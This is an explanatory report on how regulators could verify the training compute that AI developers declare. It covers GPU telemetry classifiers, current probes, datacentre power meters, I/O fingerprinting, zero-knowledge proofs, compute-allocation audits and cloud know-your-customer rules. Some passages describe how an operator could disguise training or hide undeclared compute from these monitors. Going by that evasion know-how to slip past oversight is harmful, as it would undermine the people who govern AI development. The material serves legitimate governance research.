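### Why training looks different

Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, and so about three times as much energy, because it includes a backward pass through the model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) calls this a constraint no developer can escape.

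The claim about energy per token is correct, but an inspector with a power meter doesn't know how many tokens the chip processed. A chip that processes long prompts all day can draw about as much power as one used for training. In practice, the detectors depend heavily on how the readings change over time.

The easiest part of training to recognise is the update, when the chip changes the model's parameters. Before the update, the chip multiplies large tables of numbers and draws a lot of power. During the update, it spends most of its time moving parameters to and from memory, so its power draw drops briefly. In a large training run, thousands of chips also pause together to exchange results. Chips running inference don't pause together in a regular pattern, because customers' requests arrive at irregular times and differ in length.

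### Readings from the chip itself

Nvidia's chips have built-in counters that any monitoring program can read without slowing the machine. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of these counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. The runs included training AI models, using trained models, and unrelated work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

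The researchers used the recordings to build a random forest, a program that makes hundreds of decision trees from labelled examples and takes a majority vote. On runs that were not among its examples, it correctly labelled 98.2 percent of the 30-second recordings as training or not training. It was also more than 99 percent accurate on each type of chip when they left that type out of the examples.

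About 3 percent of the recordings without any training were wrongly flagged as training. At that error rate, about 3,000 of 100,000 chips running inference would be flagged at any moment. A flag on one chip would therefore be weak evidence of training, but an official could still pick out a large training run, because it would keep thousands of connected chips flagged for weeks.

A bigger problem is that the readings pass through software on the machine. If a developer rents the chips, that software can belong to the cloud provider. If the developer owns the chips, the inspector has to trust the developer's system to report the readings accurately. Rahman and Tajdari say their result holds only with three protections. The owner must be unable to alter the counters' readings, a digital signature must show that nobody has replaced them on the way to the inspector, and the machine must prove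 it is running the approved monitoring program. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms on the chip, and that these would take another four years to become widespread.

### Tax-approved cash registers

Tax authorities already rely on instruments kept on the premises of the taxpayers they check. From 2011, Québec required restaurants to connect their cash registers to a sealed device that recorded every bill and printed a code on it for inspectors. Other tax authorities approve registers with a memory that the owner can't edit, or registers that transmit sales data directly. Rahman and Tajdari want much the same protections for chips, so that a chip's owner can keep it and use it every day but can't rewrite its records.

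In Hungary, shops, hotels and restaurants had to replace their registers with ones connected to the tax authority. *The effect of the introduction of online cash registers on reported turnover in Hungary* (Lovics, Szőke et al., 2019) found that businesses, especially smaller ones, reported higher turnover after the change.

Even a sealed register can't record a sale that staff never enter. The Brazilian state of São Paulo dealt with this by rewarding customers who asked for a receipt and letting them check online that the business had reported it. Naritomi (2019), in *Consumers as Tax Auditors*, estimated that retailers' reported sales rose by at least 21 percent over four years. Their reported expenses rose too, as in Ecuador, but tax revenue increased by 9.3 percent even after subtracting the rewards.

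A chip counter has an advantage over a cash register because it advances without anyone pressing a key. But a training run has no customer who could compare a receipt with the developer's report. The units are also less convenient. The counters in Rahman and Tajdari's study record watts, degrees and percentages, while a register records sales, which the owner has to declare.

### A probe on the power cable

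An inspector can avoid the operator's software by measuring the chip from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. The probe is a coil that senses the magnetic field around the cable. They recorded its signal ten million times a second.

Researchers collected 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A random forest sorted these into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even though its training examples did not include the models in each test. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers kept only one reading in 256, so the original sampling rate was higher than necessary.

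The researchers chose their settings so that every training recording contained at least one complete parameter update. That made the task easier, since the update is the clearest sign of training. A larger model may take more than five seconds per update, in which case an inspector would need longer recordings.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the opposite approach, which Scher and Thiergart (2025) had suggested in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Kimpson fitted the detector to recordings of the operator's declared work, without any examples of AI training. It raised an alarm whenever the current looked different from those recordings.

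The experiment used one H200, a small model with 168 million parameters and 23.4 hours of recordings. On the test day, Kimpson tested the monitor on 188 episodes, each five seconds to four minutes long, of training hidden within declared inference. The monitor detected all of them. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, which is weaker evidence. When an episode set off a new alarm, the median delay was three seconds.

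The evidence on false alarms is weaker. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours. The monitor raised no alarms during declared inference, but the test included less than half an hour of it, so the true false-alarm rate during inference could still be about six an hour.

An alarm from this monitor indicates undeclared work, which may not be training. The alarm was on almost continuously while the chip did undeclared non-AI work. It also came on during training in which the program discarded every update and so produced no new model. An official who received an alarm would have to ask the operator for an explanation, much as the IRS has to when a restaurant's figures don't match.

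Inspectors would also have to record each kind of declared work in advance. When Kimpson left some kinds out, the monitor raised an alarm almost all the time that the chip was idle, which made the mistake obvious. A different calibration mistake was worse, because the monitor raised no alarm during any of the 188 episodes. Kimpson therefore recommends regularly testing the monitor with work that the inspector knows is training. Recordings from a single day weren't enough, since a monitor based on them flagged 29 percent of the same inference work on other days. A company that serves dozens of models and updates its software every week might constantly need new recordings.

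### A meter for the whole building

Attaching a probe to every chip in a large data centre would be impractical for inspectors. A meter on the building's power supply would be simpler, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as ready for coarse tasks, such as detecting a large cluster. Recognising training is harder, because the meter measures only the building's total power use.

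*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates what such a meter would read. In the simulation, the chips in a large training run all calculate and then all exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second, so the building's power rises and falls at the same rate. The rate drifts as individual chips slow down or recover. The paper tracks it with a method borrowed from sonar, where it is used to follow a tone as its pitch changes.

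The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training in simulated five-minute recordings, with the false-alarm rate set at 1 percent. At that rate, a facility that only ran inference would set off nearly three false alarms a day. Combining the recordings over a whole day allowed a stricter standard of about one false alarm in a thousand days.

A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. An ordinary electricity meter that reports a total every 15 minutes would not show the rhythm in power use at all.

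These results come from a simulated building. The researchers based the training signal on published measurements of data centres, but they designed the inference signal themselves and haven't compared it with real recordings. They also assumed that one large job used 90 percent of the AI equipment's peak power. Other equipment with a regular rhythm can set off the detector, and some kinds of inference that process requests in large batches might do so too.

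Real training runs may also have slower cycles than those in the simulation. The method looks for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. For most of Llama 3.1 405B's training, each update used about 16 million tokens. By the usual formula, 16,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would need about six seconds per update, or roughly 0.17 cycles per second. Shorter cycles within each update might still show up at the meter, but finding out would require measurements at a real data centre.

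### What remains untested

None of these experiments measured a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, and the two cable studies each used one. All the chips came from Nvidia, although some leading developers train on other companies' chips.

Disguising the training lowered some detection rates, to below half in the hardest single-chip cases, though it usually also made training slower or less efficient. Rahman and Tajdari let both the operator and the monitor adapt over five rounds, so their results are the best evidence on how such a contest develops. Kimpson's simulated operator didn't adapt to the monitor. No published test has involved a real company with hundreds of engineers and months to prepare.

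The detectors' definition of training is also narrower than the law's. A detector that looks for parameter updates would probably label as inference any synthetic data generation and the attempts generated during reinforcement learning. In the earlier reinforcement-learning example, those attempts took more than half of the operations. The detector would also flag a small fine-tuning job that no law restricts.

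### Counting the operations

A detector could recognise every time that a chip is training and still not show how much training it did. It might not distinguish a model that took 9 × 10^24 operations from one that took 1.1 × 10^25, and the EU's extra duties depend on that difference. No published study appears to have measured a model's training compute from outside while allowing for a developer who might misreport it.

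An official might be able to estimate the number of operations from an electricity meter, because every operation uses some energy. If an H100 draws 700 watts while performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, each operation takes about 1.75 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so 10^25 operations take about 4.9 million kilowatt-hours.

But the energy per operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules on Nvidia's older A100 chip, depending mainly on the number format. Even within one 16-bit format, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. If the H100 varied by the same factor of two around 1.75 picojoules, the 4.9 million kilowatt-hours could correspond to anywhere from 7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 operations. The EU threshold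 lies in the middle of that range.

They then calculated how much undeclared computing a perfect power meter could miss, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared work's number format. They assumed that the inspector had already confirmed the declared work and its format. In the worst case the share was 1.16, so the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to the chip's entire capacity. The share can exceed one because the hidden work might use a faster format. Real programs may never reach this theoretical limit, but in a test Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

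If the inspector could rerun the declared work on similar chips, and if several assumptions about the hidden work held, the limit would fall sharply, to 0.059, or about 6 percent. But the rerun is useful only if the inspector also knows the chip's clock speed, and there is no trustworthy way to observe that yet. Even 6 percent isn't negligible, since on 100,000 H100s over 90 days it would amount to about 4.5 × 10^25 operations.

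*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes the closest thing to a direct count, a method engineers developed to find wasted capacity. It derives a chip's utilisation from its clock speed and a counter that shows how active its matrix-multiplication circuits are. The method works without access to the program the chip is running, and they validated it on production systems. An official could use the result in the chip-based calculation instead of the utilisation figure that now comes from the developer. But the method relies on the chip's own counters, so it has all the problems of control described above.

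An accurate count could exceed an honest declaration, because the count includes calculations that chips repeat to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares a training run of 10^25 operations while its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25.

Chip counts also don't show which model the operations went into. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a developer with its own data centre could say that 80 percent of its computing served inference when the whole facility was training one model. The paper proposes counting operations across chips. A secure processor beside each chip would attach a "receipt" to every result, recording how much computation had gone into it, and the next chip would add its own share. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, an inspector could trace the receipts back to the model's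 random starting parameters and add them up without counting any computation twice. This would come closest to a complete record of the computation used to train a model, but it needs hardware that chip makers haven't built.

### Fingerprints of network traffic

Inspectors could get stronger evidence by rerunning some of the work a developer says it did. To do that, they need to know the developer hasn't changed the inputs and outputs afterwards.

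*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that calculates a hash of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if even one character of the data changes, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash alone. The inspector keeps the hashes, while the data stays with the developer.

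Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes and asks for the data behind them. The developer sends the data to a secure facility, where computers check that it matches the hashes and rerun the declared work to see whether the same inputs give the same outputs. The inspector never reads the customers' conversations or the model's parameters. If the outputs match, the inspector has evidence of how much inference the chips did, which is one of the amounts the developer subtracts from its total chip-hours.

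The design mainly addresses who controls the instrument. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre between two cables, give each side its own copy of the signal. The inspector can check that the hashes match the real traffic, and the developer can check that only hashes reach the inspector, without either having to trust a processor the other supplied.

The device monitors the edge of the building, so it doesn't detect computing that stays inside. It is meant to make it hard to get the results of undeclared work out. Some results could still leak, because rerunning a model doesn't always reproduce its output exactly, so the inspector has to tolerate small differences. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a large facility could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They expect this gap to shrink as inference becomes more reproducible.

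The device is a design that still needs testing on real equipment. Many of its parts already exist, and the researchers estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

The developer could also prove how it trained the model. In the simplest version, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. An inspector reruns the training from a few of these copies and checks that each run produces the next copy. The drawback is that the inspector has to see the model and the data.

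A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. It is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could prove that a training run stayed below 10^25 operations while keeping the model secret. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, describes how this could work for a large model.

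Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, its starting parameters and its data, together with a maximum number of operations. During training, the chips calculate hashes of intermediate results, and network taps record hashes of the data that passes between machines. An auditor picks some of the training steps and asks about randomly chosen numbers within them. The developer reruns those steps and proves that they lead to the published hashes. Each proof also updates a running total:

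total after step t = total after step t − 1 + operations in step t

A proof is valid only if this total is no higher than the published maximum.

The auditor doesn't have to check every number. If 1 percent of the numbers in a result were wrong, one random check would have a 99 percent chance of missing the errors. The chance that 4,605 checks would all miss them is 0.99^4605, or about 10^-20. The researchers estimate that the extra work during training would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a run like Llama 3.1 405B's.

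Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, and they list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which they say nobody has done for a model with even a million parameters. They presumably mean proving the arithmetic that chips actually perform, because they also describe an earlier system that proved single fine-tuning steps on a 13-billion-parameter model by converting the calculations to a simpler form.

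Their design doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres, which together make up much of current frontier development. It also proves only what happened in the announced training run, so a developer could have a valid proof for one model and have trained another on chips the auditor didn't know about.

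## What does a mismatch between records and a declaration prove?

If the staff of the restaurant with $1,000,000 in sales reported $120,000 in tips, an official would know that the figure was too low, because the tips on card slips alone total $126,000. Computing records seldom prove that a declaration is too low. A developer might declare a training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP after renting enough chips to do almost forty times that much computation, and both the declaration and the provider's bill could be accurate.

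### Floors and ceilings

Card tips are a floor for total tips, since cash tips can only add to them. Chip-hours give a ceiling for training compute, since a chip can't exceed its peak speed and some of its hours may go to other work.

| Declared figure | What an official can conclude |
|---|---|
| Below the floor | The figure is too low |
| Between the floor and the ceiling | The figure may be true or false |
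| Above the ceiling | The figure is too high, or the records leave out some chips |

Waiters and developers who misreport usually gain by declaring too little, and officials can detect that only if they know the minimum the true figure could be. Chip-hours give them a maximum for a developer's compute but no minimum above zero, so most developers' declarations will fall in the middle row.

A declared figure above the ceiling can point to training that the records missed. Suppose a developer declares 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but its only known provider rented it enough chips for 1.5 × 10^25. Developers have little reason to overstate their compute, so the declaration may well be right, and the official should ask where the rest of the training took place.

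Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten times between the developer's own two calculations as evidence of non-compliance in their concordance test. This standard is very lenient, since results of 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 would pass even though only the first is below the EU threshold.

### A cluster of 100,000 chips

Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds. Each can perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, uses as its standard unit of computing capacity. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips can perform

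100,000 × 10^15 × 7.78 × 10^6 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The developer declares a single model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have taken the whole cluster a little over two days. An undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP would have taken less than three days, and one of 10^26 FLOP about 29 days. The chip-hours are consistent with all three runs, so they show only that the developer could have trained a much larger model, as could anyone with a cluster this size.

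The 40 percent is an assumption, so 3.1 × 10^26 operations is only a likely maximum. At full speed, the chips could have performed 7.8 × 10^26. Assuming full speed, the records alone can rule out a run of 10^25 operations only if the developer had fewer than about 1,300 chips over the 90 days. These records can clear a small company, but the companies that regulators worry about have far more chips.

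Better measurements would lower the ceiling somewhat. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate each customer's total from the number of seconds the chips were active and their utilisation. The provider would add up all the customer's jobs, check the sum against the chip-hours it had billed, and report twice a year to the US agency that enforces export controls or to an accredited auditor. If the chips in the example were active 70 percent of the time, at 30 percent utilisation, the total would fall to 1.6 × 10^26. This is still sixteen times the EU threshold, and it doesn't show how much compute went into each model.

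### Accounting for the rest of the capacity

An official who can't measure the training directly can use compute accounting, which means trying to verify everything else the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, describes a version in which a data centre's operator keeps a register of its chips' activities for a verifier to check, then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run. If the unexplained remainder, the capacity left after subtracting all verified uses, is too small for a run of 10^25 FLOP, nobody trained a separate, undeclared model of that size on those chips.

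A verifier can check an entry by rerunning part of the declared work, which shows that the chips did a particular job. The chips may also have repeated some calculations to save memory, so the verifier has to decide how many repeats to accept as normal.

Another approach is to show that the chips couldn't have taken part in a large training run, whatever else they did. An operator could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The outside connections could deliver text to customers but would be too slow for thousands of chips to train one model together efficiently. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement with cameras and visits, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this promising because it needs only minor changes to existing equipment and doesn't depend on how efficiently the chips work.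 But the slow connections could hamper services that handle images or video, and new methods might make small groups of chips more useful for training.

The second approach suits chips that a company uses only for inference. It can't help with chips on which the developer openly trains models, and the AI Act allows developers to train models of any size as long as they meet the resulting duties. Lui (2026) writes in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that it is arguably harder to check that training stays below a number of operations than to check that chips do only inference. An official checking the limit has to measure the training, whereas any training at all on inference-only chips is a violation.

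### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Two proposals from November 2026 would make this kind of accounting routine. Lifland wants audits of regular reports on how much of a company's computing goes to uses such as research and serving customers. He calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a procedure with four steps:

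1. **Logging.** The company records every job in a database, with its chip-hours, type of chip, time and user. Entries for research include the code and datasets. Entries for inference include the model and the number of tokens, and a transcript unless the customer's contract forbids keeping one.
2. **Classification.** The company converts different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s. AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs according to whether they help make models more capable. The company also estimates how much capacity was idle.
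3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, together with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.
4. **Audit.** An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that leading companies already track their computing closely to control costs and plan ahead, and that the main difficulty is sorting it into categories.

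Dean and Larsen give an example of what a company might disclose. The last column of the table applies their percentages to the 100,000-chip cluster, again at 40 percent utilisation.

| Use | Share of computing | FLOP the chips could perform |
|---|---|---|
| Research that makes models more capable | 64 percent | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| Serving customers | 19 percent | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| Serving customers, with the results also used in training | 2 percent | 6.2 × 10^24 |
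| Checking for misuse | 4 percent | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Other research | 4 percent | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Idle | 7 percent | 2.2 × 10^25 |

The top row covers training, experiments, data generation and the company's own use of AI for research. Dean and Larsen group these together because they want companies to slow down by moving computing out of this category, and only the total matters for that purpose. An official checking a compute declaration needs more detail, because even if the auditor confirmed all six shares exactly, the 64 percent could include nineteen training runs of 10^25 FLOP or none.

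The log would be much more useful than the published disclosure because an auditor could add up the compute recorded for each job that went into a model and compare the total with the declaration. The LessWrong essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* likewise argues that overall figures, such as the split between training and inference, reveal too little about whether a company has followed the rules, and it calls for evidence about each job.

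### Checking the log

The developer writes the log, so an auditor has to compare it with something the developer doesn't control. Idle time is probably the easiest entry to check, because an idle chip draws much less power than a working one. The monitor Kimpson tested, which compares a chip's electric current with recordings of its declared work, could also help check inference.

Cryptography might provide the evidence for customer inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way for a company to prove that a particular model produced a given response. If every response came with such a proof, an auditor who knew the model's size could count the tokens and calculate how many operations they required.

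The auditor would still have to convert those operations into chip-hours. In the example, serving customers takes 19 percent of the capacity, or 41 million chip-hours. At 10 percent utilisation, that is enough for a model with 200 billion active parameters to generate about 37 trillion tokens, so a developer that had generated this many would seem to have accounted for all 41 million chip-hours. But if the chips actually ran at 12.5 percent utilisation, the same tokens took only 33 million chip-hours, leaving 8 million, enough for a training run of about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. Even with perfect proof of what the chips produced, the auditor therefore needs an accurate measurement of how efficiently they handled inference.

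Random checks would help to find large jobs that the company had put in the wrong category. Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to describe perhaps 30 projects from the "other research" row, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used. An auditor could extend the method to the whole log by picking chip-hours at random and examining the jobs they belonged to. If a job used a share s of the total, the chance that n picks include it at least once is

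1 − (1 − s)^n

A run of 10^25 would use 3.2 percent of the capacity in the example. Thirty picks would have a 62 percent chance of including it, and 141 picks a 99 percent chance. An auditor could manage that many checks, provided they can tell from the code, the data or a rerun what each job was. The method can't find a job that is missing from the log, so the auditor also has to check that the logged chip-hours add up to the full capacity.

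### Is an error of 6 percent small enough?

Dean and Larsen think their basic procedure wouldn't be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. This hope is based on argument and hasn't been tested in a trial. In the version on their organisation's blog, they say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

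If the error is 6 percent of total capacity, it comes to about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in the example, or 13 million chip-hours, more than four times what DeepSeek reported for training V3. An official could rule out a separate undeclared run above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, but not one above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The unexplained chip-hours are too few for 10^26 operations, whatever utilisation is assumed. Even at full speed, in a number format twice as fast, they would allow only about 9.3 × 10^25 operations.

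The same percentage is more of a problem in a larger cluster:

| Chips used for 90 days | Total capacity (FLOP) | 6 percent of capacity (FLOP) | Enough for an undeclared run above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^24 | Neither threshold |
| 50,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 9.3 × 10^24 | Neither threshold |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 500,000 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 9.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
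| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 10^25 and 10^26 |

With about 54,000 chips, the 6 percent is large enough for a run of 10^25 operations, and with about 540,000 it is large enough for a run of 10^26. To rule out an undeclared run of 10^25, an auditor would need an error below 3.2 percent with 100,000 chips and below about 0.3 percent with a million. Newer chips are faster than the H100, so a company would reach these points with fewer. Unless the thresholds rise, audits have to become more accurate each time companies expand their data centres.

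The remainder also grows with time. In two weeks, the 100,000 chips could perform 4.8 × 10^25 operations, and 6 percent of that is 2.9 × 10^24. That is too little for a training run of 10^25 operations, but training can continue across reporting periods, and after eight weeks the four remainders add up to almost 1.2 × 10^25. The auditor therefore has to keep a running total, which would reach 7.6 × 10^25 after a year.

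These figures all concern a separate model that the developer didn't declare. Making the declared figure wrong takes much less computing. The developer in the example declared 8 × 10^24, so spending another 2 × 10^24 on the same model would bring it to the EU threshold. That extra computing is 0.6 percent of the cluster's capacity, about a tenth of the error that Dean and Larsen hope for. If the cluster had 10,000 chips, an error of 6 percent would be just small enough to confirm that this model was below the threshold.

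### When records can provide a floor

An official needs evidence about the training run itself to contradict a low compute declaration the way card slips contradict a low tip declaration. Someone other than the developer has to identify the job as training and measure how long it lasted, how many chips it used and how fast they worked.

Erben and colleagues suggest that hardware could give the first evidence of a large training run, if a customer used tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for long enough. That would be a good reason to investigate, but companies also use large networked clusters for inference. The detectors described earlier could strengthen the evidence, though they achieved their high accuracy in tests on a few chips and in simulations.

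Suppose an inspector establishes that 20,000 of the chips worked together on one training job for 20 days, and measures their utilisation at 35 percent. Those chips performed 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The developer declared 8 × 10^24 for that model, so it appears that the declaration is false and the model is over the EU threshold.

The records don't yet prove either conclusion. If the chips repeated calculations to save memory, and this added a third to the operations the training needed, the total without the repetition is 9.1 × 10^24. If a tenth of the time also went on work lost when machines failed, the total falls to 8.2 × 10^24. The declaration is still slightly too low, but the model is now below the threshold if the law doesn't count repeated or lost work. The 30 percent margin in the Commission's guidelines would also cover a true figure of up to 1.04 × 10^25.

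To calculate a floor, the inspector has to use the lowest plausible value for everything that hasn't been measured, just as a ceiling requires the highest. With 40,000 chips instead of 20,000 and the same deductions, the floor would be 1.6 × 10^25. This is twice the declared figure and well outside the permitted error, so the inspector could be confident that the declaration was wrong, but wouldn't know from this alone whether the developer had lied or made a mistake.

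Circuits that count operations inside the chip could replace the estimate of utilisation. One design in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* would put 10,000 small metering blocks on each chip and take up less than 1 percent of an H100's area. No working prototype exists. The count would also need proof that the operations were for training, because a total for everything the chip did would only set another upper limit on training compute.

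Erben and colleagues suggest spot checks on models declared well below the threshold, which could look for understatements without any records from the hardware. Language models tend to improve predictably with more pre-training compute, so an official could test a model and estimate how much it probably took. If a model declared at 8 × 10^24 performed as well as others trained with 5 × 10^25, the official would have a reason to ask questions. But a better algorithm or data could produce the same result, so performance doesn't prove that the developer used at least a certain amount of compute.

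### Comparing the remainder with estimates of cash tips

An auditor calculates the unexplained remainder much as the IRS estimates unreported tips from a restaurant's sales, by subtracting one large number from another. A small mistake in either number can therefore cause a large mistake in the result. For the million-dollar restaurant, assuming an 18 percent tip rate overstated total tips by 11 percent but overstated unreported tips by 56 percent. If an auditor of the 100,000-chip cluster believed that 94 percent of its capacity was verified when the correct figure was 91 percent, the true remainder would be 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 50 percent more than the auditor's estimate.

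The IRS can treat its result as an estimate of missing income, because most customers tip and the card slips give some idea of how much. But there is no typical share of unexplained chip-hours that was used for training. The hours could result from incomplete logs, broken machines or an auditor's wrong assumption about inference. The 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in the example is the most that an undeclared run could have used at 40 percent utilisation, and if the company is honest, there was no such run.

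Tax is also due on the total, while a compute threshold applies to each model. The Supreme Court could therefore let the IRS tax Fior D'Italia on all its unreported tips without determining which waiters received them. An AI regulator needs to know how the total was divided. If 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP of unexplained computing was split evenly among fifty small experiments, each used less than 4 × 10^23, far below any of the thresholds. If it all went into one model, the developer broke EU law by not declaring it.

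Unexplained computing is weak evidence against a developer, but it could help officials decide whom to examine. The IRS already looks for restaurants whose reported tips are low compared with their sales. A regulator could look for developers that leave an unusually large share of their computing unexplained, once it had audited enough companies to know what share is normal.

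## Which computing leaves no record with an outsider?

A cash tip is hard to check because nobody outside the restaurant records it. The closest equivalent in AI is training in a developer's own data centre, since no cloud provider sends a bill for it. Google and Meta train mostly this way.

No company has a record of the $12 in cash that a waiter pockets, but a data centre leaves some traces with outsiders. A seller supplied the chips, an electricity company supplies the power, and local officials usually approved the building. Each can confirm that the cluster exists, though none of them knows what the chips calculated.

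Officials can also miss rented computing. A provider may keep excellent records in a country whose government won't share them. Chips may pass from one owner to another until the authorities no longer know where they are. A developer may also rent from several companies, often for ordinary reasons such as price, and then no single company has a record of the total. If two providers each supplied enough chip-hours for at most 6 × 10^24 operations, an official would need both records to see that the developer could have done a training run above the EU threshold.

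### Knowing who the customers are

Banks must find out who their customers are, and Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal would extend this requirement to companies that rent out large amounts of computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how providers could count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

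*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment by Heim and Egan (2023) to the US Commerce Department, explains why this works better for rented chips than for sold ones. A cloud provider keeps the chip, already measures its use for billing, and can cut the customer off, while a seller can't control who owns the chip next or what they do with it.

They also wanted providers to share information about customers nearing the threshold, so that someone could add up the computing a customer had split among several providers. Competition law limits what rival companies may tell each other, so they suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. A provider would then learn only that one of its largest customers was also a large customer elsewhere.

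The Commerce Department's draft rule of 2024 would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. It would also have required reports on some of those customers' training runs, even when a provider knew only that such training was highly probable, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. Because the proposal covered only foreign customers, officials would have learned nothing from it about an American developer renting from an American provider.

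The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* appears never to have become final, since the copy in the AGORA archive of AI laws still has the status "proposed". The draft rested on two executive orders, and President Trump revoked only one, Executive Order 14110, when he returned to office. The other dates from the end of his first term, so the part of the rule about verifying identities may still have a legal basis.

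A narrower rule has been in force since 19 November 2026. It requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and certain other countries to identify their end users, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports. It also requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides such companies with a significant amount of computing. Before the rule took effect, US export controls generally didn't cover computing that a foreign customer rented remotely, a position officials had taken in 2009 and confirmed in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best American chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

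"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, that many chips would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations. Data centres that work as one system count together, which partly addresses the problem of computing spread across several sites.

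This rule therefore covers customers far below the EU threshold, but only if they or their parent companies come from the listed countries. It is meant to keep American computing away from those companies. The details could still change, since the department is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

### Registers of clusters and chip sales

Identifying customers doesn't help officials check a developer that has no provider. They would need a list of clusters instead. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster with a fast enough network and a theoretical capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second. Erben and colleagues suggest that the EU could use a similar rule.

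The American reporting limit was 10^20 operations per second. Reaching it takes about 101,000 H100s, so a company with 50,000 would not have had to report them. Over 90 days, those 50,000 chips could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations, enough to train a model above California's threshold. The reporting requirement ended with the order, and neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act restored it.

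A regulator could begin a list of clusters without any new law, because companies often publicize them. Meta, for example, announced the purchase of 350,000 H100s. Erben and colleagues propose adding records from chip sellers, who could be required to disclose large transactions. These records would cover chips in a developer's own data centre, which cloud companies' records do not. They would also give officials a very loose upper limit on the developer's computing. Meta's 350,000 chips could perform about 10^27 operations in 90 days.

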